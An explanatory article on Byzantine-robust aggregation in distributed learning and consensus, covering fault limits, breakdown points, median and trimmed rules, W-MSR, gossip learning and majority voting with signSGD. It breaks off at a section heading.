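# Byzantine-robust aggregation: how many faulty or malicious participants majority and median rules can tolerate

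## The problem of faulty participants and the terms it uses

Byzantine-robust aggregation is the task of combining reports from many participants into one result when some participants may be broken or malicious and nobody knows which. A participant can be a sensor, a phone, a computer that does part of a model's training, or one of several language models answering the same question. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the n reports into one result, such as an average, a median or a majority vote. An average can tolerate no bad participants, while a median can tolerate any number below half, provided that one trusted machine receives all the reports. Without such a machine, the limit may fall to one third.

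### Ten reports of one number

Suppose ten participants measure the same quantity and send their readings to a server, the trusted central machine that receives all reports and applies the rule. Eight send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1. The other two send 1,000 each. The mean of all ten is 200.8, while the median, here the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values in order of size, is 1.05. If the two had sent a million each, the mean would be 200,000.8 and the median would still be 1.05.

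The median stays near the honest readings because it depends on the order of the reports and hardly at all on the size of the extreme ones. A reading of 1,000 shifts the median by the same amount as a reading of 1.3, because both are above the middle. The number of bad reports does affect the median. If two more participants go bad, one of those at 0.9 and one of those at 1.1, the median of the six honest readings and four 1,000s is 1.15, still between two honest values. If one of those at 1.0 also goes bad, the sixth value in the ordering becomes 1,000 and the median jumps to 500.6.

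A useful guarantee has to hold even when nobody can identify the faulty participants. The server could delete the 1,000s in this example because they are obviously false. But two faulty participants that each sent 1.3 would raise the mean to 1.06, and nobody could tell them from honest participants with slightly poor instruments.

### Who counts as Byzantine

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, through malfunction or malice, and may collude with others. An honest participant follows the procedure, though its report may be noisy or wrong. Usually, n denotes the number of participants, f the number that are Byzantine, and α the fraction f/n.

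The definition deliberately leaves out motive. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, data poisoning (the planting of misleading training examples) and malicious players who control part of the network. A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers all of these. Most authors also assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that a faulty machine has complete knowledge of the system, and limits only the number of machines that are faulty in any one iteration. Real attackers will often know less, but this pessimistic assumption means that the guarantee does not depend on keeping the rule secret.

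Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, count biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, but a participant with biased data can still be honest by the definition above. A hospital with unusually old patients, for example, may follow the procedure exactly and still send a report unlike the others. Differences between honest reports that come from different data are called heterogeneity. A rule that uses only the reports cannot reliably tell such a hospital from a saboteur.

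### A round of training, and why the average fails

Much of the theory concerns reports that are long vectors. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a list of possibly billions of numbers, to reduce a measure of error called the cost. The gradient is the vector of slopes of that cost, and a small step against it lowers the cost. When the work is too large for one machine, many machines estimate the gradient in parallel. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, describes one round of this parallel training as follows.

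1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a random sample of data and computes from it an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient. A Byzantine worker sends any vector it likes. If a vector fails to arrive, the server puts zero in its place.
3. The server applies the aggregation rule F and takes a step of size γₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

In this model, the honest estimates equal the true gradient on average, and their random errors are independent. Averaging the estimates cancels much of this error, which is why F is ordinarily the average. The model also assumes a reliable server. Blanchard and colleagues note that standard replication techniques can remove this single point of failure by running copies of the server on several machines.

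Federated learning is the variant in which the data stay with the participants, called clients. Chen and colleagues name Google's system as an application of their setting. A client may send back updated parameters instead of a gradient. In *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) split each iteration into a local step, in which every participant adjusts the parameters using its own data, and an aggregation step, commonly a mean. If all clients start from the same parameters and take one local step of the same size, averaging their new parameters is equivalent to averaging their gradients and then taking one step of that size. With more local steps the two results differ, but the server still averages vectors it cannot check.

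That is enough for a single Byzantine worker to take complete control. Let an attacker control worker n, know the other n − 1 vectors, and want the average to come out as some vector U. The attacker sends

Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

To make the average equal a chosen vector U, an attacker sends n·U minus the sum of the honest vectors. The honest vectors then cancel when the server adds up all n vectors, and dividing by n leaves U. With nine honest readings that sum to 9, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −59. In training, a natural choice of U is −g, where g is the honest gradient, so that every step increases the loss. If the nine honest workers all sent g, the tenth would have to send −19g.

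Blanchard and colleagues prove this as a lemma for every linear combination with non-zero weights, so giving some workers more weight than others does not help. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero only if it already knew which worker to exclude. An attacker who cannot see the other vectors can no longer make the average equal U exactly, but can still move it arbitrarily far by sending a very large vector. Capping the length of each vector would prevent this, but the resulting rule is no longer a linear combination and has limits of its own.

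### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted reports that can push a rule's result arbitrarily far from the honest one. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it for a sample of n values as k/n, where k is the smallest number of values that can be replaced to change the result without limit. For the mean, k is 1. For the median, k is (n + 1)/2 rounded down, which is 5 when n is 10 and matches the jump to 500.6.

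Some sources define the threshold as the largest fraction of faulty values that still leaves the error bounded, rather than the smallest fraction that makes it unbounded. The lecture slides *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) use this definition, which gives 4/10 for the median of ten values and 0 for the mean. Both definitions describe the same behaviour, and for large n both give one half for the median. In a group of ten, however, confusing them changes the count by one participant, so comparing thresholds across papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

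The definition also requires results that can move arbitrarily far apart, so it doesn't suit a vote between "yes" and "no". For votes, a sensible alternative is the smallest fraction of participants that can change the winner, which depends on the size of the honest majority. The breakdown point can also depend on the data. Some robust rules use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, to decide what counts as an outlier. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal, in which changing one more number to that same value reduces the measure to zero. Its breakdown point there is 1/11, while for eleven distinct numbers it is 5/11.

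### Surviving and being accurate

A rule survives an attack if its error stays bounded, and it is accurate if that error is small. The breakdown point concerns only survival, and Loh calls it "a very rough notion" that ignores how the data are distributed.

The median can be less accurate than the mean even when nobody attacks. Schroth and colleagues give the median an efficiency of 2/π, about 0.64, on normally distributed data, compared with 1 for the mean. This means the median of 100 honest reports is about as precise as the mean of 64. In their simulations without malicious participants, training converged fastest with the mean and slowest with the median.

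Accuracy also worsens well before the breakdown point. One way to measure this is the robustness coefficient κ, a bound on a rule's squared error divided by the variance of the honest reports. Smaller is better. In the example with two readings of 1,000, the honest variance is 0.015 and the squared error of the median is 0.0025, a ratio of one sixth. κ has to cover the worst ratio that any set of reports could produce. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) contains a proof of such a bound for a version of Krum, a rule that returns whichever reported vector lies closest to its neighbours:

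κ = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), for every f below n/2.

The guarantee limits the squared error to 6.75 times the honest variance when 10 of 100 participants are Byzantine, and to 153 times when 49 are. The rule tolerates the Byzantine participants in both cases, but the second guarantee may be too weak to be useful for training. These are upper bounds, and the actual error may be much lower.

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far he could trust a linear approximation he already had for the effect of a small amount of contamination, as he recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005). His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median has a breakdown point of one half, so by this rule the approximation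 is very accurate up to one faulty participant in eight and usable to a little past one in four. The rule comes from classical estimation problems and has not been proved for the training of neural networks, but it does suggest treating one half as a limit to stay well below.

Allouah and colleagues measure a trained model's accuracy by its average loss over the honest participants. An average over all participants would be meaningless, because the Byzantine ones can invent their data. They call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine participants, it finds parameters for which this loss is within ε of the best possible. A claim that an algorithm tolerates f attackers is therefore incomplete without ε.

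### Two origins

The word "Byzantine" comes from fault-tolerant computing. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport considered processors that must agree on a common value, such as the time on their clocks, by sending each other messages. Exchanging readings and averaging them fails because a faulty processor can equivocate, which means giving different readings to different neighbours, so that honest processors compute different averages. This problem does not arise when there is a server. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that they cannot, and that n processors can handle f faults only if n is at least 3f + 1.

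The problem got its name two years later from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retold it as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree whether to attack. Lamport has written that the main reason for the paper was to give the problem its new name. The first goal is that all the loyal generals adopt the same plan, and the second is that a few traitors cannot make that plan a bad one. With a trusted server, the first goal is met automatically, since only one machine computes the result. Aggregation rules address the second goal, and the paper offers two functions for combining the generals' messages, the majority and the median.

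The term "breakdown point" comes from robust statistics. Hampel gave a first version of the definition in his 1968 thesis, then defined it for sequences of estimators in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Davies and Gather credit the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. These statisticians were concerned with gross errors in data and the engineers with malicious machines, but both groups allowed a minority of the inputs to be arbitrary. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues combined the two approaches, using the traitors of the Byzantine generals problem as their fault model and comparing part of their proof to the way honest values bound a median. Current work still draws on both, and the bibliography of *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), for example, includes Donoho and Huber's paper and that of Blanchard and colleagues.

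### The choices in order

A designer should first determine which fault limit applies, because no aggregation rule can make up for getting it wrong. If a trusted server receives one report from each participant, fewer than half of the participants can be faulty. If the participants must agree among themselves through plain messages, fewer than a third can be faulty, though unforgeable signatures raise that limit.

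The aggregation rule also depends on what participants report. For discrete answers, the server uses some form of vote. For single numbers, it uses a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. For vectors, it can either treat each coordinate separately or compare whole vectors by the distances between them, and these two approaches fail in different ways.

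The fraction of faulty participants that a rule can tolerate also depends on how similar the honest reports are. Allouah and colleagues prove that the limit drops from one half to 1/(2 + B²) when honest participants hold different data, where B measures how fast their gradients drift apart as the overall gradient grows. At B = 1, the limit is one third, even with a trusted server.

The last step is testing, which should use attacks designed for the rule in use. Schroth and colleagues simulated a network of 32 participants and designed separate attacks for several robust rules. A rule usually did worst, or at least much worse than under the other attacks, when it faced the attack designed for it, even at moderate levels of contamination.

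## Choosing the fault limit that applies: one third or one half

The fault limit depends on who receives the reports, whether a participant can send different reports to different recipients, whether messages are signed, and whether anyone can distinguish a slow participant from a silent one. It also depends on what the group is trying to agree on, since agreement on a vector can tolerate fewer faults than agreement on a single number. The argument for each of the main limits is that honest parties would see exactly the same messages in two situations that require different answers.

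### One half, with a trusted server

Suppose ten participants report to a server, and five send 0 while the other five send 100. Either group could be honest and the other Byzantine. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its rule returns the same result, which must be at least 50 away from the honest value in one of them. If the second group sends a million instead of 100, that error is at least half a million, so no rule can keep the error bounded when half the participants are Byzantine (f = n/2). Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because the probability of each result is also the same in both cases. The same argument applies when more than half are Byzantine, because the attacker needs only as many liars as there are honest participants, and the others can send anything.

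When fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, the argument fails and the median is enough. If n is at least 2f + 1, at least f + 1 reports are at or below the median and at least f + 1 are at or above it. Only f reports are Byzantine, so each group includes an honest one.

The proof assumes that the server has no information except the reports, and that honest participants could have sent either value. A server with trusted data can break the tie, which is how some methods exceed the one-half limit. When honest participants hold different data, the limit of 1/(2 + B²) from Allouah and colleagues applies, and it equals one half only when B is zero.

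### One third, when participants must agree among themselves

Without a server, each participant applies the rule to the reports it has received, and a Byzantine participant can equivocate, meaning it sends different values to different participants. Suppose one of three participants is Byzantine and the honest two hold 0 and 1. In each round, the honest two replace their value with the median of the three values they know. The Byzantine participant tells the first that its value is 0 and the second that its value is 1. The first sees 0, 0 and 1 and stays at 0, while the second sees 0, 1 and 1 and stays at 1, so their values never get any closer.

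To show that no other procedure would do better, Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If a group can do this with each member in turn as commander, its loyal members end up with identical lists of n reports and can all take the same median.

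With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, it is impossible:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander told him to.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks.
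3. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. Two loyal lieutenants now do different things.

More rounds of questions do not help if the traitor lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting this kind of informal reasoning and refer readers to their 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating f of the 3f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals, so the procedure would solve the three-general problem with one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating f traitors therefore requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

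Accepting approximate agreement does not lower this requirement. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and show that a solution for three of them would also solve the original problem, because the commander could order an attack by naming one o'clock and a retreat by naming two o'clock. This matters for model training, where nearly equal parameters would often be enough for the participants.

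### Why 3f + 1 is enough

With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then takes the majority of the three orders he has. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true copies of the order out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders faithfully, so they have the same three orders and reach the same result.

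To handle more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply the same step recursively, with each lieutenant acting as commander for the order he received. The number of messages grows quickly. Sending one order to nine lieutenants while tolerating three traitors takes 3,609 messages, and the process must run ten times if all ten generals have something to report.

Many other agreement protocols count votes instead. They use a quorum, a number of matching votes large enough to settle a decision. It cannot exceed n − f, because f participants may never vote. With n = 3f + 1 this gives a quorum of 2f + 1, and any two quorums share at least

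2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

participants. At least one of those is honest, and an honest participant votes for only one value, so two conflicting values cannot both collect a quorum. For ten participants and f = 3, the quorum is seven and any two quorums share at least four members. If f were 4, the quorum could be no larger than six, and two quorums might share only two members, both Byzantine.

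### What signatures and servers change

An unforgeable signature lets any recipient check who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he cannot forge the commander's signature. A treacherous commander can still sign two contradictory orders, but once the lieutenants show each other what they received, both have proof of the contradiction and can fall back on the same default. With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues solve the problem for any number of traitors.

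That result covers only the delivery of one sender's order. If ten participants broadcast signed readings, they all get the same list of ten, but if five of the entries are false, the argument about two equal camps still applies to that list. For combining reports, signatures therefore raise the limit only from one third to one half.

A trusted server also prevents equivocation, with less overhead, because workers report only to the server. If the server is replicated, as Blanchard and colleagues suggest, workers can equivocate again by sending different gradients to different copies. The copies must then agree on what each worker sent. If they do this with unsigned messages, fewer than a third of the copies can be faulty, while the limit for workers stays at one half.

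Some networks physically prevent equivocation, for example because everyone hears the same radio signal. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses "malicious" for a participant that may lie but must tell everyone the same lie, and "Byzantine" for one that can equivocate. With ten participants who all hear one another, the paper's conditions for the averaging algorithm it studies allow four malicious participants but only three Byzantine ones.

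### Timing

The results so far assume a synchronous network, which has a known upper limit on message delays. Lamport and colleagues express this assumption by requiring that a recipient can detect when a message is missing. An asynchronous network has no such limit, so a slow participant looks the same as one that has stopped.

*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) reviews what remains possible in that case. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that exact agreement is impossible for deterministic procedures if even one participant may crash, though randomised procedures can get around this. Abraham, Amit and Dolev showed that participants can agree on a number to within any chosen tolerance when n is at least 3f + 1. An earlier, simpler algorithm from Dolev and colleagues needed 5f + 1.

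Signatures do not raise the one-third limit here. We can divide 3f participants into three equal groups, A, B and C, where C is Byzantine. Everyone in A starts with 0, everyone in B starts with 1, and the network delays all messages between A and B. The members of C act as if they had started with 0 when dealing with A, and with 1 when dealing with B. A cannot wait indefinitely for B, which may have crashed. Everyone A has heard from appears to have started with 0, so A decides on 0. B decides on 1 for the same reason. A and B can discover the contradictory signatures only when they hear from each other, after both have decided.

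A similar problem affects a trusted server that does not wait for every report. If f participants may stay silent and the server cannot tell silence from delay, it has to act once it has n − f reports. Those may include reports from all f Byzantine participants, while the f missing reports are from honest participants that are slow. For most of the received reports to be honest, n − f must be at least 2f + 1, which is the one-third limit again. A federated learning system that closes each round before the slowest phones have responded should plan for this limit rather than for one half.

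### The extra price of vectors

Vaidya and Garg also consider participants who must agree on a vector with d coordinates. They require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. When d = 1, the result must lie between the lowest and highest honest values.

Agreeing on each coordinate separately does not satisfy this requirement. In their example, three honest participants hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth is Byzantine. Separate agreement may produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each coordinate is within the honest range, but the vector adds up to 1/2, so it is not a list of probabilities adding up to 1, as every honest vector was.

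In a synchronous network the requirement can be met exactly when

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1).

The second term has a geometric explanation. Suppose d is 3, and four participants hold the corners of a tetrahedron. Any one of them may be Byzantine, and the result must lie in the triangle formed by the other three, so it must lie on all four faces. But the four faces have no point in common, so four participants cannot tolerate one fault. The same construction works in any dimension, and a simulation argument extends it to larger f.

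Vaidya and Garg prove that the stated number is enough by giving an algorithm in which every participant broadcasts its vector through an agreement protocol, so that all hold the same list. The participants then use a fixed rule to choose a point that lies in the convex hull of every sublist of n − f vectors. At least one such sublist contains only honest vectors, so the point is acceptable. Such a point always exists because, by Tverberg's theorem, any (d + 1)f + 1 points can be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls share a point. Removing any f points leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point stays inside the hull of the remaining points.

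For approximate agreement in an asynchronous network, the requirement rises to (d + 2)f + 1. Both requirements are impractical for machine learning. Even under the lower synchronous requirement, (d + 1)f + 1, ten participants cannot tolerate a single fault once d reaches 9, and a model with a million parameters would need 1,000,002 participants to tolerate one.

The tetrahedron argument does not involve equivocation, so a trusted server held to the same requirement would also need (d + 1)f + 1 participants. In practice, the requirement can be weakened. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) requires only that communication bring the honest participants closer, in average squared distance, to the mean of their initial vectors. This is enough for the paper's training method to converge, and the resulting limit does not depend on d.

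### Participants who hear only their neighbours

When participants hear from only some of the others, the harm that Byzantine participants can do depends on their positions in the network as well as their number. Four of them scattered over a network of a thousand may do little harm, but the same four could be the only neighbours one honest participant hears from. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore distinguish F-total faults, with at most F in the whole network, from F-local faults, with at most F among the neighbours of any honest participant.

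Their algorithm, W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), needs no knowledge of the network beyond a participant's own neighbours. In each round, every honest participant does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. From the values strictly above its own it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest of the values strictly below its own.
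3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

If F = 2 and a participant at 1.0 receives 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1,000 and 1,000 from its neighbours, it discards 0.8, 0.9 and both 1,000s. With equal weights, it then averages its own 1.0 with the remaining 1.1 and moves to 1.05. At most F neighbours send false values, so any false value that survives the filter lies within the range of the honest ones. Honest values therefore never leave their initial range, whatever the shape of the network.

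Getting participants to agree is harder. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight participants in two camps of four, each linked to everyone in its own camp and to two members of the other. One camp starts at a and the other at b. With F = 2, everyone discards the two values from the other camp as extreme, so no participant changes its value, even though none is faulty. The network is well connected by the traditional measure, since an attacker would have to remove five participants to split it. That would be enough to handle two liars who cannot equivocate if participants knew the network's layout and could compare messages arriving by different routes.

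W-MSR needs r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty, non-overlapping groups, at least one group contains a participant with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-participant network is not 3-robust, because nobody in either camp has more than two neighbours outside their own camp.

For F-local faults, W-MSR succeeds on every (2F + 1)-robust network, with or without equivocation. A 2F-robust network is not always enough, because for every F, LeBlanc and colleagues construct one on which W-MSR fails. When neighbours can equivocate, W-MSR succeeds if and only if the network left after removing the Byzantine participants is (F + 1)-robust. A fully connected network of m participants is m/2-robust, rounding m/2 up. If three of ten participants are Byzantine, the remaining seven are 4-robust, as required. If four are Byzantine, the remaining six are only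 3-robust and would need to be 5-robust, so the one-third limit applies here too.

Checking whether an existing network is robust means examining every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to do this for arbitrary networks. Building a robust network is much easier. Five fully connected participants form a 3-robust network, and it stays 3-robust if every newcomer listens to at least three existing members. The network can grow this way to any size and still tolerate one Byzantine neighbour per honest participant.

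Even with this guarantee, the agreed value can be far from the honest participants' average. In a simulation where all the honest values started between 0 and 1, one malicious participant could have drawn the whole network to any value in that range by starting at that value and never changing it. W-MSR is designed for single numbers. For vectors in incomplete networks, *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (Vaidya, 2013) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, but they do not match when the dimension d exceeds 1. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses r-robustness to design networks of language model agents.

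### The limit for gossip learning

Gossip learning trains a model over such a network without a server. Each participant takes a gradient step on its own data, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and moves part of the way towards theirs:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is a step size. The sum is no safer than an ordinary average, so Gaucher and colleagues replace it with robust alternatives and ask how many Byzantine neighbours any such method could tolerate.

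Their answer uses two quantities, b and μ₂. The first is the largest total weight of Byzantine links at any honest participant. The second is the algebraic connectivity of the network of honest participants, which is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. This eigenvalue is small when only a few links connect two large parts of the network. Gaucher and colleagues prove that when 2b ≥ μ₂, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of b and μ₂. In a fully connected network where every link has weight w, b is wf and μ₂ is w(n − f), so a guarantee requires n − f > 2f, or n > 3f.

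Their practical rule, CS₊, does not quite reach this limit. It shortens the longest differences xᵢ − xⱼ to a common length before adding up all the differences. If all links have weight 1, that length is the 2b-th largest among the neighbours' differences. The guarantee requires 4b < μ₂, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than one participant in five can be Byzantine. A better choice of length would reach the limit, but computing it requires knowing which neighbours are honest. Whether a usable rule can do as well is an open question. CS₊ still improves considerably on earlier guarantees. In a fully connected network with h honest participants, for example, one from Wu and colleagues covers a Byzantine fraction of only 1/(9√h), or about 1% when h is 100.

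The theorem shows that some networks with 2b ≥ μ₂ fail. A guarantee stated only in terms of b and μ₂ therefore cannot go beyond this limit, although a particular network may withstand more. Weak links seem to matter in practice. When Gaucher and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits, an attack that pushed the two most weakly connected parts of the network in opposite directions damaged three other robust rules more than two existing attacks did, but CS₊ held up well.

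### The limits side by side

| Setting | Required n | Tolerated f at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, every honest report arrives in time | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Trusted server that acts on n − f reports | 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Peers, synchronous, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Peers, synchronous, signed messages, combining everyone's reports | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Peers, synchronous, signed messages, delivering one sender's order | f + 2 | 8 |
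| Peers, asynchronous, approximate agreement on a number | 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Peers, synchronous, vector of 3 coordinates within the honest hull | 4f + 1 | 2 |
| Peers, asynchronous, the same with approximate agreement | 5f + 1 | 1 |
| W-MSR, everyone hears everyone, no equivocation | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| W-MSR, everyone hears everyone, equivocation possible | 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Gossip learning with CS₊, everyone hears everyone | 5f + 1 | 1 |

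The f + 2 in the fifth row only ensures that there are two honest participants, since one alone has nobody to agree with.

When a trusted server receives every report in time, the median can tolerate any number of Byzantine participants below one half, or up to 49 in a group of 100. People often make the mistake of quoting "fewer than one third" for any system with Byzantine participants, and a designer who plans for only 33 may reject a workable system.

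Assuming a limit of one half where one third applies is more dangerous than the reverse. The median's limit of one half does not apply when peers each take the median of the messages they receive. Suppose six of ten peers are honest, three holding 0 and three holding 1, and the four Byzantine peers send each honest peer the value it already holds. Every honest peer then has seven copies of its own value and three of the other, so taking the median never changes its value, and the honest peers never agree.

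A protocol's stopping rule can also limit the Byzantine share to one third. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language model agents play an agreement game in which none could equivocate, but still kept the Byzantine share to one third or less. The game ends only when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, so a larger share of Byzantine agents could withhold their votes and prevent it from ever ending.

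## Majority voting over discrete answers and gradient signs

A majority vote can be used when each participant reports one of a few discrete answers, such as yes or no, a category, or the sign of a number. If all honest participants give the same answer, n = 2f + 1 participants are enough to tolerate f Byzantine ones, because the honest answer gets at least f + 1 votes and every other answer gets at most f. When honest participants disagree, the vote tolerates fewer Byzantine participants, and sometimes none.

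### The lead an honest answer needs

Suppose A honest participants give the leading answer and B give the runner-up. The f Byzantine participants do the most damage by all voting for the runner-up, so the leader is certain to win only if

A > B + f.

For example, seven honest participants split 3–2–2, and three colluders join them. If the colluders all vote for one of the answers with two votes, it wins five to three, although only 30% of the group is Byzantine, which is below both one third and one half. Two colluders would have been enough to win, and one could have forced a tie. If the honest votes had split 5–1–1, the leading answer would have won five to four against the same three colluders.

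The colluders won because honest mistakes added votes to their answer. If they had voted for an answer that no honest participant gave, they would only have tied with the leading answer at three votes each. An attacker who wants a particular false answer to win therefore needs more colluders when few honest participants find it plausible.

The required lead is larger if it is measured before the attacker takes anyone over. *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021) studies participants who meet in pairs and must work out which of two preferences most of them started with. An adversary can make f supporters of the leading preference behave like supporters of the other, and no algorithm can tell them from real ones. Each takeover moves one vote to the other preference and shrinks the lead by two, so the original lead must be more than 2f. For example, a single takeover turns a 6–4 lead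 into a 5–5 tie. This stricter condition applies when a designer measures the lead in a trial where all n participants are honest.

For larger groups it helps to write the lead as a share of the honest votes, m = (A − B)/(n − f). The leader then survives if

α < m/(1 + m).

The 3–2–2 split has m = 1/7, so fewer than one participant in eight may be Byzantine.

### Voters who are sometimes wrong

With two options, suppose each honest participant gives the right answer with probability p, and every Byzantine participant gives the wrong one. The expected number of right votes is (1 − α)np. This has to exceed n/2, so

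α < 1 − 1/(2p).

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, derive the same limit for votes on gradients.

| Honest accuracy p | Byzantine fraction must be below |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 44.4% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 28.6% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% |
| 0.55 | 9.1% |

The relationship is a curve that is steepest near p = 0.5, although Mengoli and colleagues call it linear. Raising honest accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 12 percentage points to the limit, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds fewer than six.

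The formula compares expected votes, so a small group can stay within the limit and still often choose the wrong answer. With ten participants, three of them Byzantine, and p = 0.8, the right answer wins 58% of the time and ties another 28%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the vote is right about 71% of the time, compared with 80% for a single honest participant. With 100 participants, 30 of them Byzantine, and the same p, the right answer wins roughly 95% of the time.

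### Condorcet's jury theorem

The improvement with size is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with the same probability p above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability tends to one. At p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors if both options are equally likely beforehand.

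Byzantine voters reduce the group's average accuracy. If they always choose the wrong option, the average is (1 − α)p, and the majority in a large group is reliably right only when this exceeds one half, which is the limit in the table. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a related case, the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters guess at random and a small fraction know the answer. The guesses roughly cancel, so the informed few decide the vote in a large group. For the same reason, any fixed fraction of colluders will decide a large enough vote when honest voters are only guessing.

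The independence assumption is the most likely to fail. If every honest participant copies the same source, 101 votes contain no more information than one, and the majority is right with probability p regardless of the group's size. Language models that make the same mistakes come close to this case.

Accuracy must also exceed one half on each individual question, and a good average can hide questions where it doesn't. Honest participants who are right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time on four questions in five and 20% of the time on the fifth. The vote tolerates a Byzantine fraction of up to 47% on the easier questions, but on the hard one the majority is usually wrong even without an attacker, and adding honest voters makes a wrong result more likely.

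### Voting on gradient signs

Training a model seems a poor fit for voting, since gradients are long vectors of real numbers and no two workers are likely to send the same one. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, turn each coordinate into a question with two answers. One round works as follows:

1. Each worker estimates the gradient from its own random sample of data, called a mini-batch.
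2. It sends the server only the sign of each coordinate, +1 or −1.
3. The server adds up the signs for each coordinate and sends back the sign of the total, which is the majority's answer.
4. Each worker moves every parameter by the same small step η against the majority sign.

Suppose five workers estimate one coordinate as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −1,000. Their average is about −200, but three of the five signs are positive, so the majority vote is positive. An attacker gains nothing by sending a huge value. The workers and the server also send each other only one bit per coordinate instead of the usual 32.

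Discarding the gradients' sizes can make the vote wrong even without attackers. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a gradient estimate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The true gradient is the mean, 4.1, but about nine in ten workers send a minus sign, so the vote moves the parameter the wrong way. To exclude such cases, they assume that the noise in each coordinate has a single peak and is symmetric about the true value. An honest sign is then more likely to be right than wrong unless the true gradient is zero. The noise was close to this shape for three randomly chosen parameters in an image-recognition network they trained.

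### Which attackers the signSGD theorem covers

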